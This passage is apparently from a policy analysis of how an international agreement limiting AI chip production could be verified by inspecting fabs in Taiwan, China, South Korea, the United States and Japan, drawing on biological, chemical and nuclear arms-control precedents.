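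A declaration is easier, because nobody else has to sign it. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But France is a recognised state, and nobody could easily take Taiwan to court over a broken promise. A new president in Taipei could also interpret the declaration more narrowly. A declaration might still serve for the first few months, while the parties work out a firmer arrangement.

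A contract is attractive because it would treat TSMC as a company and avoid the question of Taiwan's political status. TSMC already accepts audits by customers and conditions on its American licences, and it could agree to cameras and seals in the same way. But it could not make commitments for Micron's plant in Taichung or the island's independent packaging companies, and it has no power to search buildings it does not own. If TSMC broke the contract, the inspectorate might only be able to claim damages. Washington could make the contract much stronger by making TSMC's supply of American equipment conditional on compliance.

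Beijing's consent on Taiwan's behalf would not get inspectors into TSMC's factories, because the company's guards would take orders from neither Beijing nor the inspectorate. Taipei would probably object too, as it has to a similar arrangement in public health. In 2005 the World Health Organization's secretariat and Beijing reached an understanding that routed many of the secretariat's contacts with Taiwan through the Chinese government, and Taipei has protested ever since. Yet Beijing might need to give some form of consent for its own sake, so that inspections did not appear to imply recognition of Taiwan. The IAEA's 1972 idea of acting quietly and keeping Beijing informed suggests a solution. Beijing could announce that it had no objection, Taipei could announce that it alone had invited the inspectors, and the inspectorate could decline to comment on either statement.

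The nuclear rules are most useful on the question of inspectors' nationality. The IAEA proposes inspectors by name, and the host can object to them. Under a similar rule, Taipei could reject every Chinese citizen. Beijing would surely claim the same right over Americans at SMIC, so inspectors at both the Taiwanese and Chinese fabs would come from third countries. American officials would then lose the chance to see SMIC for themselves, which some of them consider the main purpose of the monitoring.

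The arrangement with the fewest obvious objections would combine several of these options. Taiwan would take part as a separate customs territory, sign with the inspectorate through a representative office, and allow inspectors from third countries at the gates of its fabs. China and the United States would receive the same results at the same time. Beijing would still have to trust a count that no Chinese official had made, and Taipei would have to give a rival something valuable in exchange for a benefit that goes mainly to others.

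### Would moving production to the United States help?

If TSMC made its AI chips in Arizona, Washington could admit inspectors without asking Taipei. American policy is already pushing production to the United States. Under a trade deal that Taiwan and the United States signed in 2026, Taiwanese technology companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production, and the United States lowers its tariff on most Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened 100 per cent tariffs on chipmakers that did not manufacture in the United States. The deal still needed approval from Taiwan's opposition-controlled legislature when The Decoder reported on it.

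The terms would leave much of TSMC's production in Taiwan. While a company is building an American plant, it may import chips tariff-free, up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity. Once the plant is running, the allowance falls to 1.5 times what it makes. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, calculated that all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan would be free of tariffs once 40 per cent of its capacity was in the United States. For example, if TSMC processed 100,000 wafers a month, 40,000 of them in America, it could import the other 60,000 tariff-free. After that point the tariff would give TSMC no further reason to move production, and more than half of it would still be outside the United States.

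TSMC's plans fall short of even that. It expects about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity, at two nanometres and below, to be in the United States by the early 2030s. The Financial Times put this at only about 10 per cent of TSMC's present worldwide capacity, and the share could shrink as the company expands in Taiwan. Deputy Premier Cheng Li-chiun said the investment figure reflected companies' existing plans, and that the aim was not to move the industry abroad.

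Many Taiwanese would resist a larger move because they believe the world's dependence on their fabs gives other countries a reason to defend them. They would not want to lose that protection to make inspections easier. Beijing also objects. Its officials accuse Lai's government of giving TSMC away to the Americans, and they would be unlikely to welcome an agreement that sped this up, even if it made the fabs easier to visit.

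Governments could agree that TSMC would make AI dies only in Arizona and leave phone processors and other chips to Taiwan. The dies would also have to be packaged in the United States, or inspectors would need to track them across the Pacific. But the fabs in Tainan would still be able to make AI dies, and Beijing would want proof that they had stopped, so someone would still have to check the boxes of wafers at the gate.

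## Whether unequal burdens would sink an agreement

Even if the parties solved the legal problems and Taiwan found a way to take part, the same inspection rule would burden some of them far more than others. China and the United States would make the agreement, but most advanced AI chips and memory come from Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would have to persuade their companies and voters to accept it.

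### A ledger of burdens

The table lists what each party would give up and gain if inspectors monitored every fab that makes AI logic dies or HBM. The market shares date from 2025, and the last column follows the MIRI draft.

| Party | Sites opened | Share of world output revealed | Secrets at risk | Information gained | Say in the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | SMIC and Huawei-linked fabs; CXMT; probably YMTC | A small share of AI logic; very little HBM | Suppliers and progress with domestic machines, which Washington could use for sanctions | Output of the fabs that supply American companies | Veto |
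| United States | TSMC in Arizona; Samsung in Texas; Micron in Idaho | A minority of advanced logic, but growing | Micron's processes; Nvidia's and Google's designs and orders | China's output, for which it now has only rough estimates | Veto |
| Taiwan | TSMC's advanced fabs and packaging plants; Micron in Taichung | Most of the world's advanced logic; some HBM | TSMC's recipes and yields; details of the sites that an attacker could use | China's output, if the inspectorate shares it | None |
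| South Korea | Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory plants | About 79 per cent of HBM | Methods of making and stacking memory that CXMT could soon use | The same as Taiwan | None until the Council admits it |
| Japan | Micron in Hiroshima | Part of Micron's 21 per cent of HBM | Micron's processes; Japanese machines in other countries' fabs | The same as Taiwan | None until the Council admits it |

These burdens have no common unit, but a rough calculation shows what South Korea might be risking. If SK Hynix kept making $62 billion a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, a leak that cost it 2 per cent of one year's profit would cost about $5 billion. If the chance of such a leak were 5 per cent, the expected cost would be about $250 million. Nobody knows the real chance, and SK Hynix's profits may fall. Still, the other parties might be able to cover the expected cost, even though the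 worst case would be very expensive.

South Korea would get little in return that it could not get otherwise. If the agreement made AI development safer, South Korea would benefit, but so would countries with no fabs. Japan would open only one important site, but the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron has sold many machines to Chinese fabs and could lose those customers if inspectors' reports led to new sanctions.

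Negotiators could not remove the inequality by counting sites differently. Suppose China had eight relevant plants, Taiwan eight, South Korea six, the United States four and Japan one. If all five opened every plant, China would open eight and the other four parties 19 in total. If the other four together had to open only as many as China, 11 of their plants would stay closed, and nobody could account for those plants' output. If each party had to open four plants, Japan could not comply because it has only one.

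### Russian inspectors at Pfizer

The closest precedent for Chinese inspectors at TSMC is a series of visits in the 1990s, when the United States, Britain and Russia sent experts to one another's biological laboratories and factories. Some of the sites belonged to private companies with trade secrets.

The visits came about after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a secret Soviet programme to make biological weapons. The Soviet Union had promised not to have one when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has no inspection system. President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to see the suspect sites. At first he asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected to visit Western sites too.

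American and British experts visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991. At one institute, their hosts kept them out of some laboratories, claiming that quarantine rules required it. At another, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In December a Soviet team visited four sites in the United States. It saw derelict equipment from the biological weapons programme that the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed that the Americans were keeping the equipment in reserve.

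In September 1992 Russia admitted that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention until that March, and agreed to open its laboratories on a reciprocal basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992). Russia, the United States and Britain planned rounds of four visits, but never made clear whether Russia would open as many sites as each of the other two or as many as both together. China could start the same argument over how many sites each side must open by treating the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as one side.

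The limit of four also caused problems at shared sites. Two of the Russian plants shared their sites with other organisations that the visitors suspected. Russian officials would let the visitors see those organisations' premises only if they gave up a visit elsewhere. Under a similar quota for fabs, SMIC would have a reason to count the two fabs joined by a bridge as separate sites.

When Russia's turn came in February 1994, its experts asked to see two Pfizer sites, in Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut, and gave 48 hours' notice. The Vigo plant had been part of the American weapons programme in the Second World War. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The visits probably did Pfizer's business no harm, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry.

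The next month, the Russians went to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. It had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Officials from the foreign and defence ministries helped the company prepare, and the company handled the visitors' requests without difficulty. Pfizer may have had more to lose, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests a government can make an inspection much easier for a company.

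Reciprocity gradually came to dominate the talks. David Franz, an American participant, recalled negotiating in Moscow in October 1994 over the number of laboratories each side could see in return for opening one of its own, the size of the visiting teams and what the hosts could cover up (Virtual Biosecurity Center, 2011). Franz thought the talks would have gone better with more scientists and less effort to extract a confession. The visits stopped, and in 1996 the Americans did not answer a letter from Russia's foreign minister. Western inspectors never got into the Russian military's biological sites.

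David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, thought the demand for reciprocity had diverted attention from Russia and let it make accusations of its own. He also thought reciprocity had kept the visits going and probably made them easier for the directors of secret Soviet institutes to accept. Reciprocity might similarly help Beijing if it had to persuade SMIC to admit inspectors. With chips, reciprocity would be less of a diversion, because China would have a real interest in TSMC's output, whereas the Soviet Union had little reason to suspect Pfizer.

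### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

While these visits were failing, a much larger group of countries began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to add inspections to the BWC. They soon disagreed about who should bear the burden, and each side backed a formula that could be called equal but suited itself. Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year, ten for each of five groups of countries (Tucker 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). Developing countries called equal quotas discriminatory and wanted visits allocated by the number of relevant plants, which would have sent most inspectors to the West.

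According to Tucker, China was among the countries in these talks that wanted to end export controls on biological equipment between members, and it also wanted tighter limits on what inspectors could see. China might take a similar position in talks on chips.

PhRMA, the trade association that represented American drug companies, accepted inspections only where there was evidence of a violation and three-quarters of the protocol's governing council had voted to inspect. It also wanted the inspected company to make the final decision on what was secret. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in one microbe that makes human insulin, for example, had an estimated value of more than $1 billion. In January 1998 the White House ruled out random visits, as PhRMA wanted, but it had not consulted PhRMA while working out its position. The chemical industry, by contrast, had advised American negotiators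 since 1978.

PhRMA did not oppose every kind of inspection. In August 2000, some of its representatives and arms control specialists from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote a joint paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues). Both groups supported yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but they disagreed about routine visits, which the FAS specialists thought essential and the companies thought too risky.

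Klotz and colleagues also agreed that site managers, not the government, should decide what inspectors could see, within constitutional and national security limits. Companies would approve any declaration about their own plants and comment on proposed inspectors. TSMC would probably like these terms, but SMIC would get them too, and American officials would suspect that Beijing was making the decisions for SMIC's managers.

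The protocol failed on 25 July 2001, when Ambassador Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. His reasons, printed in USINFO's *Text* (2001), a US government publication, included several that a chipmaker might give:

- Thousands or tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant, so inspectors could visit only a few. Most visits would also take place in the countries least likely to cheat.
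- A plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market and its likely profits.
- If a company covered its equipment to protect secrets, a competitor or a hostile government could claim that it was hiding weapons work.
- Some delegations wanted export controls to end once the protocol took effect, and one had called trade secrets a concern of "only a few advanced countries".

The United States was the only country at the talks to oppose the protocol, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Other countries had expected American criticism, but few expected Washington to reject the negotiations as well as the text (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau's *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, 2002). Some delegations considered going ahead without the Americans. Tucker writes that the chairman, Tibor Tóth, saw no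 point in this because the United States had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. A compute agreement would depend on TSMC and SK Hynix in the same way, though neither Taiwan nor South Korea would have the formal veto that Washington used in Geneva.

### Did the drug companies kill the protocol?

Kelly believed that the reaction of Pfizer, and later of PhRMA, contributed to the American decision. Mahley denied that lobbying had decided the matter. According to USINFO's *Transcript* (2001), he said at a press conference that all the government agencies involved had judged whether the protocol would meet American security objectives at an acceptable cost. Both could be right, because the companies' fears could have shaped the agencies' view of the cost. Mahley also had an obvious reason to play down the companies' influence, and in his own speech he named business secrets as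 one of the things at risk.

A later academic study mostly blames the government. It argues that the State Department made the industry more wary by mishandling a Pfizer visit in 1994. The Pentagon and the CIA also had secret research on biological defences to protect. Whitehair and Brugger report that Secretary of State Colin Powell said Bill Clinton's administration would probably have rejected the protocol too, but that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy, wrote that it would have "embraced" the agreement. If Harris was right, the timing supports the study's view, because the change of president mattered more than PhRMA's objections, which were much the same before and after it.

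The study also describes how the companies affected the outcome indirectly, because their demands for limits on access helped to weaken the proposed inspections, and American officials then doubted that the inspections would catch anyone. Something similar could easily happen with fabs. TSMC might win the right to cover its machines, and SMIC the right to withhold its list of suppliers. An American official could then point out, correctly, that inspectors would miss 6,000 hidden chips. Each concession that made the companies more willing to accept the agreement would also make it harder to defend in the Senate.

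Trial inspections might have shown how much access inspectors needed. Congress required some in a 1999 law, but neither Clinton nor his successor held them, according to CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004). Its 14 contributors, specialists with long experience mostly in the drug and biotechnology industries, proposed a detailed plan for trials. Inspectors would spend five days at a volunteer company's plant, where they would tour the site, read records, interview staff and check one answer against another.

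The company could black out confidential data unrelated to the convention. It could also place an observer inside the inspection team to hear its private discussions. The specialists counted 16 similarities with inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found only two ways the trials would be more burdensome: the team would be larger and might stay longer. But drug companies have to admit the FDA to sell their products, and they had no such reason to admit treaty inspectors.

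A chip trial could follow the same plan without any agreement with China. American engineers could spend five days at a fab in Arizona, counting wafers and inspecting machines under managed access, and then write down everything they inferred about the yield and the process. TSMC could check their answers, and both governments would have better evidence about leaks than they have now. The trial would show what a trained spy could learn only if the team included people with that kind of experience.

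### Unequal terms that states have accepted

Other governments have signed agreements whose inspections fell mostly on them. Countries without nuclear weapons did so when they opened their civil nuclear plants to inspectors under the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of that treaty together, so West Germany and Japan were in much the same position as South Korea would be under a compute agreement. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would leak commercial secrets and that American and British companies, which would not be inspected, would gain an advantage.

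President Lyndon Johnson tried to meet this complaint in December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect every American nuclear plant except those with direct importance for national security. The offer covered more than 80 reactors, and Britain made a similar one two days later. The inspections were meant to spread the commercial burden, much as Soviet inspectors at Magna satisfied the principle of reciprocity. The IAEA inspections could not show whether the United States was making nuclear weapons, which the treaty allowed it to do anyway.

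The offers did not make the burdens equal. The American one took effect only in 1980, and the IAEA has used it at a small number of sites, partly because it prefers to spend its money where inspections can detect a violation. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) says that countries were still complaining on grounds of "equity and universality", as they had in the 1960s. It reports that in 2013 a member of the agency's board urged all the nuclear powers to offer more plants, especially those that enrich uranium or reprocess fuel.

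West Germany and Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty by early 1970 but did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976. By then they had won gentler terms, under which inspectors would concentrate on nuclear material at agreed points in a plant and use checks by Europe's own nuclear agency. Japan held out for treatment as good as the Europeans had. South Korea might likewise accept fewer rights than the United States but refuse to sign if Taiwan got better access terms.

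In return for accepting the NPT's unequal terms, countries could also buy nuclear technology more easily and had some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. West Germany and Japan had American military protection as well. South Korea already has that protection, so Washington would have to offer it something else.

China is one of the nuclear powers that the NPT exempts from inspection, but it has accepted some. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, signed in 1988, took effect in September 1989, before China joined the NPT. China lists the civil plants it is willing to open, and can remove them from the list, while the agency chooses which listed plants to inspect. The agency has inspected a power reactor, a research reactor and a uranium enrichment plant with Russian centrifuges, so China has admitted international inspectors to a factory that held Russia's secrets as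 well as its own.

That is encouraging, but a similar arrangement would be useless for counting chips. If Beijing could choose which fabs to list, SMIC could make its AI dies in the others. China also risked little in 1989, because its weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors and nobody would use the agency's reports to cut off China's supplies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention survived a period when the burden of inspections was seriously unequal. In 1998, Europeans were hosting most of the industrial inspections because the United States had not declared its plants. They protested but did not leave. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, members insisted that inspectors make their first visits to American sites before returning to other countries. The Europeans could reasonably expect the imbalance to end once Washington passed its implementing law, whereas South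 Korea's burden under a compute agreement would last as long as SK Hynix led the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### American officials in Chinese offices and factories

China has also allowed some checks by American officials that were one-sided in practice. The best known are the audit inspections Beijing accepted in 2022, when well over 100 Chinese companies faced removal from American stock exchanges if the inspections stayed blocked for three years in a row.

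The August 2022 deal let the American audit regulator choose which firms and audits to examine. Its staff could see complete files and interview anyone who had worked on them. Beijing stressed instead that the Americans would obtain files through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Both accounts could be true, and each government could defend its own at home.

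Beijing also seems to have limited what the inspectors might see. Two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and the oil refiner Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but their departure also took some of the most sensitive files out of future inspections. A fab couldn't avoid inspection in a similar way unless it stopped making AI chips.

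In May 2023 the regulator reported that its inspections had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed. That November it fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong $7 million because staff had shared answers to training tests. Inspectors kept their access afterwards, so Beijing was willing to tolerate some embarrassment to keep its companies on American exchanges.

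Checks on imported technology are closer to what a fab inspector would do. Under a 2004 understanding, American export control officers visit Chinese companies to see whether they are using American goods as they said they would. Chinese commerce officials arrange the visits and accompany the officers. The checks are not reciprocal, because Chinese officers make no such routine visits to American factories.

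The checks did not always happen on time either. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department said that if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, the department would move to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days it could put the company on the much stricter Entity List. Chinese cooperation improved quickly. The department took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List that December and another 27 the following August.

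The chipmaker YMTC, by contrast, went on the Unverified List in October 2022 and on the Entity List two months later, when Washington said it might pass American goods to Huawei. A Chinese fab manager could conclude that cooperating with inspectors offers little protection once Washington regards a company as a threat.

### What persuaded the side that gave up more

| Case | Price of refusing | What the inspected side got | Role of the companies | Who inspected |
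|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological visits, 1991–94 | High for Moscow, low for Pfizer | Return visits for Moscow, nothing for Pfizer | They joined late and under pressure | Officials of rival governments |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Very low for the United States | Little that Washington wanted | PhRMA had little part in the talks | A new international body |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Limits on trade with members | Normal trade with members | The industry advised negotiators for years | An international body |
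| NPT, for countries without weapons | Pressure from allies and suppliers | Nuclear technology and more security | They asked for limits on inspectors | The IAEA |
| China's safeguards agreement | Low | A better reputation as a nuclear trading partner | The state owned the plants | The IAEA |
| Chinese audits, from 2022 | Removal from American exchanges | Continued access to American investors | Most listed companies wanted a deal | American regulators |
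| Checks on Chinese importers | Loss of American supplies | Continued supplies | Many wanted to stay off the lists | American officials with Chinese escorts |

The consequences of refusing seem to have mattered more than whether the burdens were equal. China admitted American officials when its companies would otherwise have lost money, and the United States abandoned the biological protocol when doing so had few consequences for it. Similarly, American chemical companies feared losing exports if Washington stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, while drug companies could go on selling without a protocol.

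Trust in the inspectors had less effect on whether they were admitted than on what happened once they arrived. Beijing let Americans read its companies' audit files and Moscow let experts visit its laboratories, though neither government trusted them. Russian hosts concealed so much that the visits increased suspicion, whereas the Chinese companies' auditors handed over what the Americans needed because a failed inspection would have revived the threat to remove their clients from stock exchanges.

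Washington has already used up much of its leverage over SMIC. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, and export controls deny it the best machines. Washington could still hurt it, for instance by stopping the repair of its foreign machines, but SMIC would lose less by refusing inspectors than a Chinese company listed in New York would have lost in 2022. Washington would probably have to offer something, and it might give up less by offering equal access to TSMC than by offering lithography machines. Taiwan would bear most of the burden of that offer.

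TSMC and SK Hynix would lose much more by refusing. Under the MIRI draft, a fab without acceptable monitoring would have to stop making AI chips, and the US government could add pressure through its control of American equipment. The companies would probably have to give in, but the Pfizer visits suggest that relying on pressure is risky, because a company can admit inspectors once at a vice-president's request and then spend years opposing the next agreement. SK Hynix matters far more to South Korea's economy than Pfizer does to America's, so the South Korean government would find its opposition harder to ignore.

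Compensation for leaks could make some difference. The United States and China would gain most of the information, so they could reasonably be asked to pay it. They might be more willing to pay than to give Seoul a vote on the rules for its own fabs, because a vote would add another possible veto.

### Where the comparison with biology fails

Mahley's strongest objections apply less well to chips. Biological inspectors could have visited only a small sample of many thousands of sites, and a country could make a dangerous quantity of anthrax in a modest laboratory. The most advanced AI logic dies come from fewer than 20 plants, and inspectors could watch all of them. Will Carpenter, who represented the American chemical industry in arms talks and helped write the 2004 plan, scored weapons by how hard they are to monitor. In CSIS's account, he gave nuclear weapons 1, chemical weapons 10 to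 100 and biological weapons 100 to 1,000. Chips would probably be towards the easier end of that scale, because inspectors would count objects from a few large factories.

Inspections at TSMC would also serve a purpose. Mahley complained that most biological visits would go to honest countries and find nothing useful, but the dies that reached Huawei came from TSMC, and an agreement that capped production would need a count from every large producer, honest or not. South Korea and Taiwan would carry a heavier burden because they make more of what the agreement limits, and they could still call that unfair.

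Trade secrets are a greater problem with chips. Pfizer feared that its visitors might pass something to an unknown competitor, whereas SK Hynix knows that CXMT wants to make HBM and has the Chinese government's support. The nuclear inspectors who visited West Germany and Japan did not work for a state that was trying to overtake those countries' reactor makers with stolen technology, or at least the two countries could object to any inspector they suspected of working for one.

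The largest difference is that most of the burden would fall on countries outside the US–China bargain. The United States had agreed to the Russian visits to Pfizer and had sent its own experts to Russia in return. West Germany and Japan had years to win better terms before they ratified the NPT. If the United States and China set the rules for fabs before consulting South Korea and Taiwan, both might delay in the same way, and China could keep SMIC closed to inspectors until they had finished negotiating.
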